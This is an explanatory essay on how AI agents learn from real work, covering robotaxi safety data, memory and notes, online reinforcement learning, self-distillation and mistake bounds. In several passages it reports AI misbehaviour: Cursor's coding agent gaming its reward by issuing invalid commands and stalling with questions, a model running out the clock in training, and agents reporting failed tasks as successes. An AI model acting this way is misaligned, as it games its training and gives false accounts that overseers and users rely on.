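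In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its researchers counted only the crashes in Waymo's reports that were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The study included crashes without injuries, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%.

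These figures cover only part of what can go wrong. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Crash statistics don't include the delay because there was no collision.

The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had its most recent serious trouble. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted. It continued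 to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Driverless cars had encountered construction zones many times before. Waymo can simulate road blockages, so it could probably have tested its cars on a closed freeway with patrol cars across it. Whether or not it did, more than 270 million driverless miles and billions of simulated ones had not made its cars reliable in this situation. Their excellent average performance on city streets was a poor guide to how they would handle freeways, where the hazards are different.

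But the suspension also shows that a company can limit the consequences of a mistake. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways but kept using them for the work they already did well.

### The teenage driver

The AI Futures Project writes that some teenagers are passable drivers after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. At an average of 30 miles an hour, twenty hours is 600 miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 30,000 times as far on public roads by January 2020, before the company had opened its driverless service to everyone. The comparison shows that a learner can learn to drive without millions of miles of practice.

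However, by 16 the teenager has spent roughly 80,000 waking hours watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do next, and has usually been a passenger for years. In the twenty hours, they only have to learn to control the car and apply the rules. A self-driving car needs an equivalent of those 16 years, and general models trained on text and video may now provide part of it. For example, Waymo uses Google's Gemini to help its cars interpret scenes such as a vehicle on fire, and Genie 3 to simulate such scenes.

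The teenager also hasn't finished learning. Many American states require about 50 hours of supervised driving before a test, then restrict driving at night or with young passengers. Drivers aged 16 to 19 are still nearly three times as likely per mile to be in a fatal crash as drivers aged 20 or over, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The difference is due partly to youth and partly to inexperience, and new drivers gain the experience they lack on public roads.

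People accept that teenagers drive badly while they learn because there is no other way to produce experienced drivers. They wouldn't let a robotaxi company put thousands of cars that drive like teenagers on the road and wait for them to improve. Twenty hours of practice makes a teenager a passable driver, whereas Waymo's years of work produced a driver with far fewer injury crashes than the average adult. A fairer comparison would use the time Waymo's cars took to become as good as a new driver, but no one knows how long that was.

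So the teenager example is good evidence for Cotra's view that better general abilities can replace most of the practice in a particular job, but weaker evidence that they can replace all learning from mistakes on the job.

### How far driving resembles office work

Driving has a much stricter standard than most office work. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in every 53,000 trips of five miles. In the earlier example, a travel company could accept one failure in a thousand bookings, even if a typical failure caused a missed meeting. A robotaxi's failure rate therefore has to be more than 50 times lower just to match human drivers.

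A single error can also end a company's chance to learn on real roads. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, Waymo's main American competitor at the time, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. The risk is lower in a job such as travel booking, where one wrong hotel reservation would be very unlikely to close a company.

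Many office mistakes can also be undone. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that in the physical world "there is no click reboot or reload or refresh." Office agents can do permanent damage too, but usually only at a few steps, such as payment, which the software can hold for approval. Steering can't be held for approval in this way, because almost any movement of the wheel at 65 miles an hour could do permanent damage.

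A booking agent can also stop more safely than a robotaxi. If it can't work out what to do, it can pass the request to a person, and the worst result is usually a delay or a higher fare. A stopped robotaxi is a danger on a freeway, and the ambulance in Austin shows that stopping can do harm in a city too. The agent also has more time to respond. Waymo finds that models that reason about images and language are too slow to control a car directly, but a traveller wouldn't notice if the agent took another minute to check the dates.

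On all these counts, two decades is too pessimistic an estimate for most office agents. In other ways, though, driving is easier to learn. Traffic lights mean the same thing in Phoenix and Atlanta, so what a car learns in one city is useful in the next. Two travel desks in the same building may have different policies, suppliers and unwritten habits, so Waymo's success in new cities is weak evidence of how well an agent would do at a new client.

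Driving mistakes are also much easier to notice. A crash is obvious, the car's sensors record it, and American law requires the company to report it. Claude's false police tip went unnoticed for more than two months, and a travel company might never learn that its agent keeps choosing slightly worse flights. A robotaxi also gets clearer requests, because the passenger enters an exact address, while a business traveller may ask only for a trip to New York on Tuesday afternoon.

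## How agents learn from their own work after release

Waymo can use one awkward stop in Phoenix to change how its whole fleet drives, because it controls the cars, the driving records and the software. A company that sells a booking agent has less control. Suppose the agent sends a traveller to a client's old office in New York, and she replies that the client has moved to New Jersey. What the developer does with her reply determines whether the agent still has the right address next month.

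### Keeping the whole history

The developer can keep everything, so nobody has to judge what is worth keeping. The surrounding software adds each finished booking to the model's input and puts the next request at the end, so the new address is still in the input when a colleague plans a trip to the same client.

But a long input takes up a lot of computer memory. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens, or roughly 33 days of a travel desk's work, would therefore take up 320 gigabytes for a single client. Researchers can compress this, but the history still grows for as long as the agent works.

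Keeping the history of an agent's work works well while that history fits in the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of related tasks in which an agent can learn something early that helps it later. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database gives prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and an agent that remembers this needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

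They ran each agent once with its history and once with a fresh start for every question. They then calculated its gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the history provided:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The highest gain across the six sequences was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history. Learning was very uneven. In sales forecasting, Sonnet was outscoring a copy without the history by the third problem, but on a set of medical studies it learned almost nothing.

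### Notes and retrieved memories

The agent can also save short notes, such as "client now in New Jersey". Once there are too many to include in every input, a search program retrieves the ones that seem most relevant to the new request. The lesson can be lost if the agent doesn't write the note or writes it too vaguely. The search may also miss the note because the next traveller names a person at the client instead of the company.

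Asawa and colleagues compared the gains from full histories with those from notes that the agents kept themselves:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Notes were worse for two of the three models. Specialised memory systems had mixed results. With GPT-5.4, one called Mem0 matched the full history's gain at about the same cost, while another, ACE, achieved less than half the gain at more than three times the cost. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may take better notes.

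Agents can learn from notes on their successes as well as their mistakes. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested an agent on sequences of 200 tasks for each of four users. The agent gave better answers with notes on its failures, its successes or both than with no notes. It chose tools most precisely and finished in the fewest turns with notes on successes alone, but did best overall with both kinds.

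Elaborate methods can also do worse than simple ones. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several with retrieving the full records of the most similar past tasks. Condensing the records into general strategies could help on website tasks, but several of the methods did worse than retrieval on tasks with software tools. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports that its own memory method improved results on three tests. In one test, the agent received the correct answer after every attempt, which few customers would provide.

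The most realistic test of a whole job so far is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 professionals helped to write. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, each set in a particular occupation, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average, before it can move on. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. When it received feedback on failed submissions and a second try, it completed 47.7% of the assignments, but all five in only 23.3% of the sequences.

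Feedback and a second try raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. Some of that gain would come from the second try alone. To find out how much the agents' memories contributed, the researchers would have to erase those memories before each sequence and run the exam again. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends making this kind of comparison before crediting an improvement to memory.

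### When experience makes an agent worse

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a lesson goes out of date. In one example, an agent scheduled an event in a simulated calendar and correctly listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" without announcing the change, and asked for another event. The agent used the old name. The calendar accepted the request but stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

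The researchers also tested changes that weren't in the documentation, such as reversing a priority scale so that 4 was the highest instead of 1. Six models succeeded on 63% of these tasks with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. The current experience came from a task the agent had already done correctly, after the user had told it what the numbers meant. So the improvement from 63% to 100% didn't depend on a mistake.

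The usefulness of such a memory depends on how often the tools change. If a fraction *q* of them have changed since the agent last used them, its success rate with memory is (100 − 77*q*)%. This is higher than the 63% it achieves without memory as long as *q* is below about 48%. Memory is much less useful when the documentation is good. In that case, agents without experience succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience on 26–49%. At rates of 95% and 40%, for example, memory does more harm than good once more than about one tool in twelve has changed.

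The agents with experience had mostly stopped checking the documentation, and at most 6% of their attempts began with a search of it. They often copied the old field name even when the tool's current definition showed the new one. With complete documentation, they reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. If an airline redesigned its booking form, such agents could therefore fail repeatedly without anyone noticing until travellers reached the airport.

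Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. Another remedy may need fewer calls. When the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves and included one check, the agent copied the check, which removed most of the harm. A good note might therefore explain both how to make a booking and how to confirm that it went through.

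### Corrections saved for the next version

To improve every client's agent, the developer can use past failures to train the next version. Staff search the records for mistakes, and an expert writes down what the agent should have done. The developer then trains on the corrections, tests the new version and releases it. This resembles DAgger, an imitation learning method, except that the agent makes its mistakes on real work.

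GitHub uses a cautious version of this process to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in Copilot, its coding assistant. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month, some to fix problems that developers have reported. It tests each candidate offline, and then engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use it daily. GitHub tries only the most promising candidates on a small percentage of real requests and measures how often people accept their suggestions.

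Finding the lessons in an agent's work takes a lot of effort. In *Learning on the job*, a talk about training agents inside companies' own workflows, Feng (2026) says people still have to read the records, describe what needs to improve and select the examples. Customers' reactions are only a rough guide. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations with chatbots, and only 1% were positive. Some complaints were unjustified, for example when a model had correctly refused a request. Some users also fix a mistake without reporting it, such as a traveller who changes a badly chosen hotel.

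### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor, a code editor, trains a model called Tab on live use throughout the day. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that programmers respond to each suggestion almost at once.

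Their simplified example of the reward gives the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It learns from the rewards when to make no suggestion, so nobody has to program a rule for that.

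The calculation behind each update assumes that the current version of the model produced the data, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours and, at the average rate, covers 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The model had mainly learned when not to interrupt, from an enormous number of mistakes that each briefly distracted a programmer.

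Patel argues in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that this works because the model learns the same thing from every user. Tab never sees the same programmer in the same situation twice, but it gets enough requests to compare different programmers in similar situations, much as a simulator allows comparison by replaying one situation. A travel company with 1,000 bookings a day would need about 68 years to collect 25 million bookings. Each booking contains more information than a keystroke, so the company might need far fewer, but a single client's habits would still provide very little data for this method. The company also couldn't let its agent experiment as freely, because trying an unusual flight on a real traveller risks more harm than showing a programmer a bad line of code.

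### The same method on a coding agent

Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger changes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor derives rewards from billions of tokens of real use, adjusts the model's weights, and tests for lost abilities before release. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

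These are modest gains for a model that had already practiced extensively in simulation. They fit the view that simulated practice can supply most of an agent's programming skill and real use can refine it. But Jackson and colleagues say the refinement has to come from real use because simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A booking agent rewarded for avoiding complaints could similarly learn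 to put off bookings by repeatedly asking travellers whether they were sure.

Agents can also learn to game their training in simulated practice. Feng describes a training run that dropped any attempt that ran out of time, so the model learned to use up the time on hard problems. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, because users want the work done. Users would notice if an agent stopped editing their code, but they are less likely to notice if it booked slightly worse flights, since few travellers compare the alternatives.

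### Training the agent to work without its notes

Live reinforcement learning reduces a user's reaction to a score and discards most of what the user said. For example, the correction "The client has moved to New Jersey" becomes a low score. Self-distillation instead trains the agent on the content of the message.

It uses the same model in two roles. As the teacher, the model has the request *x* and some extra information *c*, such as a note or a correction. As the student, it has only the request. The student writes an answer *y*, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two roles give to each token:

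log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *c*, earlier tokens) − log π(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

The result is negative for a token that the extra information makes less likely, such as the start of the old address, and training then makes the student less likely to produce that token. Where the teacher gives New Jersey a higher probability, training raises the student's probability for it. Eventually the student should give the right address without the note in its input.

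This method needs no score and only one attempt at each task, so it could suit work that nobody can rerun. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations as the extra information. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one, so it could teach itself a lot. The researchers also trained it on articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% when a model had the right article in its input.

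Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and its results depended on how well the model could use the demonstration. It did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights but seven points better for one with 14 billion, which is encouraging for the much larger models in commercial agents. As a side effect, the student sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", copied from the teacher, even though it had been given no text.

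A user's reply can replace the demonstration. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 14,000 real conversations, using each user's next message as the extra information. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and its other results improved slightly too. A smaller model improved on two tests but got worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The conversations came from older chatbots, so none of these models was learning from its own work. The researchers used only simulated people to test whether models could adapt to individual users.

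The teacher can also be wrong. If the traveller meant that only the client's sales team had moved, but the model infers that the whole company has, self-distillation puts that error into the weights, where it is harder to find than a sentence in a file. Feng says that models have so far learned specific new behaviours this way, and that nobody knows how far the method can generalise.

### Forgetting old skills

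A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training that improves one can damage another. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting matters most for an agent that learns continually, because even tiny losses add up. If each update weakened an old skill by 0.1% and nothing restored it, a model updated every five hours would retain about 17% of that skill after a year.

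Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as the model started learning the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which used feedback such as error messages instead of demonstrations, reported a better balance of learning and forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning.

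In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then tested that second version on a longer sequence of mathematics, science, tool use and coding, and got nearly the opposite result. The model learned faster at first with self-distillation, reaching 56.4% in mathematics compared with 44.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any of this training. When the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model collapsed almost completely. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model less at each stage but left it better than it started in every category.

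These experiments used different tasks and different kinds of extra information, so self-distillation may be safe with good demonstrations and unsafe with rougher feedback. That would be a problem for learning on the job, where feedback is usually rough. The more stable method has to compare several attempts at the same task, and as Feng points out, nobody can rerun a customer's conversation to get them.

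The developer can reduce forgetting by mixing old tasks into the new training, or by testing for it and rejecting harmful updates, as Cursor does. Notes avoid the problem because they don't change the weights.

### How much a model learns from a few experiments

An agent that learns more from each attempt needs fewer attempts, so fewer of the mistakes it learns from have to affect customers. The best recent evidence that models are getting better at this comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

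They compared the models with 24 human experts, taking the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Patel's doubts about progress in sample efficiency are about training, whereas these models learned from results in their input while their weights stayed fixed. An agent that learns this quickly in its first week at a company would need far less retraining. But a model that starts with a good guess can also reach a good result quickly, and the score doesn't distinguish this from learning. Most of the stronger solutions combined published techniques, and none of those examined used an entirely new one.

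The setting was also unusually easy for the models, because each experiment returned a clear and accurate score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Most office work resembles this harder version. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI booking agent with the same habit might conclude from one late flight that an airline is unreliable.

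Kanke (2026, *rTaste*) found weaker evidence of good judgement. Six models proposed 415 experiments and ranked them before anyone ran them. A model's first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that AI reviewers later valued most. But the study did not show that the models' rankings worked better than picking the experiment each model had written down first.

### Late results and private records

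Most of Composer's users react to an edit within an hour, but a traveller may discover an agent's mistake only at the airport three weeks later. An accounts department may notice a wrong refund only at the end of the quarter. If the developer updates the agent every five hours, a complaint that takes 30 days to arrive concerns a version 144 updates old. The current version may no longer make that mistake. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

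The developer may also never receive the records. A travel client's files contain passport numbers, medical needs and sometimes the location of a secret merger meeting. Feng describes one compromise, in which the client runs the agent inside its own software and the training system receives only the requests to the model and the model's replies. The client doesn't have to share its code, but the requests still contain the travellers' details.

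A client that refuses even this can keep the agent's notes on its own computers. Many lessons, such as a supplier's move to New Jersey, are of no use to other clients, so nothing is lost by keeping them there. But each client's agent would also have to learn general lessons separately, such as how an airline's new payment page works. The client could share those without revealing anything private, if somebody first sorted them from the rest.

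Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. In June, Patel wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he hadn't yet seen a model learn different things for different users through live training. For now, models adapt to different users mostly through notes.

### Practice built from real work

Patel speculates that agents could go well beyond keeping notes by "dreaming", or rehearsing in copies they build of a user's work. Coding agents already have a command that condenses a long session into a short summary. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel imagines another command that would use a huge amount of computing power to build these copies and train the model's weights in them.

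Suppose a hotel sells its last room while an agent is entering a traveller's details, and the agent pays for a room that is no longer available. The agent could then write a small copy of the booking system in which rooms sell out mid-booking, along with a program that checks the result, and attempt the booking a thousand times overnight. With this kind of practice, it might need to make each kind of mistake only once on the job. The situation would still come from real use, as Narayanan expects, but most of the practice would take place in simulation, as Cotra hopes.

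Developers already do parts of this. DeepSeek's agent writes practice tasks and the programs that check them, and Waymo turns unsatisfactory drives into simulated tests. But engineers run both processes for the whole company, and nobody has shown that an agent can run one alone for a single client.

Rehearsing in a simulated copy would probably work best for software, where the agent can compare its copy with the real website. People are harder to copy, and the agent could easily get them wrong. If it wrongly decides that the lawyers who fly home before a holiday dislike morning flights, a thousand rehearsals with simulated lawyers who dislike them will reinforce the mistake. It would do better to ask the real lawyers before it starts.

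## How many mistakes an agent must make before it is reliable

A travel company considering a booking agent would want to know how many trips the agent will get wrong before it becomes reliable, but nobody seems to have measured this for a capable agent. Cotra's guess of 10,000 examples was about training data in general, not mistakes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, explain that researchers lack the necessary records. Registries of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents attempted, so they can't provide a failure rate. Controlled experiments count both failures and attempts, but mostly use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers inserted. A proper measurement would require logging every failure on real work, along with the agent's version and how many tasks it had done by then.

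But we can work out a plausible range for the number. Under ideal conditions, an agent could learn a rule with fewer than 20 mistakes. Under less favourable but still reasonable assumptions, it could make 5,000 mistakes before its failure rate fell to one in 10,000.

### Proving that an agent is reliable

An agent could be good enough on its first day without its employer being able to tell. Finding out requires a great many bookings, but very few of them need to contain mistakes.

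If the agent fails on a fraction *f* of bookings, its chance of completing *n* independent bookings without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This is about 5% when *n* is 3/*f*. So if the agent completes *n* bookings without a failure, its employer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes 300 bookings without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000, and 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

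Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's driverless cars reached about that distance in mid-2026. It takes much less driving to show that a car has fewer of the more common accidents. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a car had a lower rate.

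The test is strict. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 bookings has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. An agent twice as good has a 22% chance, and one ten times as good has a 74% chance. The employer can allow one failure by extending the test to about 47,000 bookings, or two by extending it to about 63,000. The employer can identify a bad agent quickly. One that fails on 1% of bookings will typically make its first mistake within about 100 bookings, and the employer can stop the test there.

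An agent that learns on the job is harder to prove reliable, because 30,000 clean bookings are evidence only about the version that made them. Pan and colleagues warn that such evidence goes out of date when the model, its tools or the documents it relies on change. A company with 1,000 bookings a day would need 30 days to complete the test. A developer that released new versions as often as Cursor does would replace each one before its test was finished. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change as a repair, retesting whatever it could affect, and comparing the failure rate before and after.

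The company can save a lot of time if it knows which bookings are risky and tests those directly. Suppose trips needing a visa make up 1% of bookings. To show that they cause less than one failure per 10,000 bookings overall, the company has to show that the agent fails on less than 1% of visa trips, which takes 300 visa trips without a failure. If it picked bookings at random, it would have to test about 30,000 to include that many visa trips. It could also run the 300 trips in simulation in an afternoon, but the result would hold only for simulated trips. In either case, the company can't target risks that nobody has thought of.

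### The fewest mistakes a learner could make

In the best case, learning takes very few mistakes. For example, an agent might have to decide whether each trip needs a manager's approval. It starts with a million candidate rules, exactly one of which is right, and is told after each trip whether it decided correctly.

For each trip, the agent applies every remaining rule and goes with the answer that most of them give. If that answer turns out to be wrong, the agent discards every rule that gave it, which is at least half of them. After *m* mistakes, no more than 1,000,000/2ᵐ rules are left. The right rule is never discarded, so at least one rule always remains, and *m* can't exceed 19. Computer scientists call this method the halving algorithm.

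The limit grows slowly with the number of candidate rules. An agent that began with a billion rules would make at most 29 mistakes, only ten more than the limit for a million. An agent can therefore consider many strange rules without making many more mistakes, as long as the right rule is among them. For example, if no candidate rule involves public holidays, the agent will never learn why the lawyers want to fly home early.

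The kind of feedback the agent gets matters more. If there are ten airlines to choose from and the customer says only "wrong", as few as 10% of the rules may give the most popular answer. Each mistake is then guaranteed to eliminate only a tenth of the remaining rules, and the limit on mistakes rises from 19 to 131. If the customer names the right airline, the limit goes back to 19. The rules that gave her answer can't outnumber those that gave the agent's wrong one, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules.

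Customers also make mistakes, and a single false complaint would make the agent discard the right rule for good. A safer method keeps each rule that gets a decision wrong but halves its influence. Each mistake the agent makes then reduces the rules' total influence by at least a quarter. If the best rule disagrees with the feedback *m* times, the agent makes at most about 2.4 × (*m* + 20) mistakes. With ten false complaints, the limit is about 72 mistakes.

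These limits apply to one decision. At 19 mistakes per rule, an agent could make 950 mistakes learning a job that depends on 50 unrelated rules. The limits also don't restrict when the mistakes happen. If a rule matters only on trips to one country, the agent might not get it wrong until its third year.

### Asking instead of guessing

The agent could avoid many of these mistakes by asking someone when its candidate rules disagree. In the earlier approval example, with a million rules and accurate answers, the agent would ask a manager whenever a large enough minority of the remaining rules disagrees with the majority. Otherwise, it would follow the majority.

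| The agent asks when | Most mistakes possible | Most questions possible |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19 | 0 |
| At least 10% of the rules disagree with the majority | 5 | 131 |
| At least 1% disagree | 2 | 1,374 |
| Any rule disagrees | 0 | 999,999 |

In the third row, the agent acts alone only when fewer than 1% of the rules disagree. If it is wrong, fewer than 1% of the rules remain. Three such mistakes would leave fewer than one of the original million rules, so the agent can make at most two. Each question removes at least 1% of the rules, so it can ask at most 1,374 questions.

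The best threshold for asking a manager depends on how much a mistake costs. If a question takes $5 of the manager's time and a mistake wastes a $285 ticket, a 10% threshold has the lowest maximum cost, $2,080. If a mistake costs $14,985, a 1% threshold is better. Removing the last two possible mistakes could take nearly a million questions, more than any manager would answer.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied a harder problem, in which the person being imitated, whom they call the demonstrator, doesn't always make the same choice. Their agent has many models of what she might do, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models gives it. Suppose one of these models gives the morning flight a 70% chance and the evening flight 30%, while another gives each 50%. The agent then books the morning flight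 with a probability of 50%, books the evening flight with a probability of 30%, and asks her with the remaining 20%.

As a result, the agent never takes an action on its own if any model it takes seriously predicts that she wouldn't. Under certain assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often, and that events she would have been extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the agent is in charge. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. This result doesn't need that assumption, so it could in principle apply to real clients.

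In the toy example, a travel agency has three demanding clients who want restaurant recommendations. The demonstrator decides by intuition whether each restaurant should have, for example, vegetarian options or a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it handled roughly 12,300 requests and asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left.

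The proof alone does not imply such a good result. It limits the sum, over all decisions, of the cube of the agent's chance of asking. If the agent in the toy example initially considered every model equally likely, that limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice. The guarantee also requires one of the agent's models to match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

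Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell considered mistakes that nobody can recover from in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Their agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of getting through each decision safely. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor about a substantial share of its decisions indefinitely or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while the additional risk also shrinks towards zero.

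So an agent can replace most of its mistakes with questions, but it has to identify the cases where it's likely to be wrong. An agent that fails on 5% of bookings could report 95% confidence in every one. That confidence would be right on average, but it wouldn't help the agent decide which bookings to ask about.

Rabanser and colleagues separately measured how well models estimate how often they succeed and how well they tell their successes from their failures. Newer models are noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, they have also generally become better at telling successes from failures. On GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and working with files, that ability hasn't clearly improved, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. The models also gave their confidence after finishing each task, with a full record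 of what they had done, whereas a booking agent has to decide whether to ask before it pays.

### A long tail of rare failures

An agent learns much more slowly if it has to encounter many different problems. Suppose, for example, that after *T* tasks an agent has failed *k*√*T* times in total, where *k* is a constant that depends on how good it was to begin with. Its current failure rate is the slope of this curve, *k*/(2√*T*). To reach a target rate *r*, the agent therefore needs (*k*/(2*r*))² tasks, during which it makes *k*²/(2*r*) mistakes.

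| Starting constant *k* | Target failure rate | Tasks needed | Failures along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 million | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 50 |

A curve like this could arise even if the agent never made the same mistake twice. Suppose that for every kind of failure that comes up at least once in 100 bookings, there are ten that come up at least once in 10,000, and a hundred that come up at least once in a million. If the agent fixes each kind of failure the first time it happens, the number of failures grows with the square root of the number of bookings. Learning faster from each example wouldn't help, because the agent would still have to wait for each kind to occur.

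This also explains why preparation is so valuable. Suppose a simulation includes nine in ten of these kinds of failure, both common and rare, and the agent practises until it has met all of those. Only a tenth remain to discover on real work, so *k* falls from 1 to 0.1. The number of real failures needed to reach the target depends on the square of *k*, so it falls by a factor of 100. A simulation that included only the common kinds would prevent many early mistakes, but it would be much less useful because the agent would still have to wait for the rare ones to occur on real work.

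The square root is just an assumption, and the answer depends enormously on it. If failures grow as *T* to some other power, with *k* still equal to 1, then reaching one failure in 10,000 requires:

| Failures grow as | Tasks needed | Failures along the way |
|---|---|---|
| *T*⁰·³ | 93,000 | 31 |
| *T*⁰·⁵ | 25 million | 5,000 |
| *T*⁰·⁷ | 6.6 trillion | 940 million |

Engineers have used curves like this since the 1960s to track machines that they repeatedly test and repair. The power is unknown for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say the same statistical methods would work once somebody collects the records.

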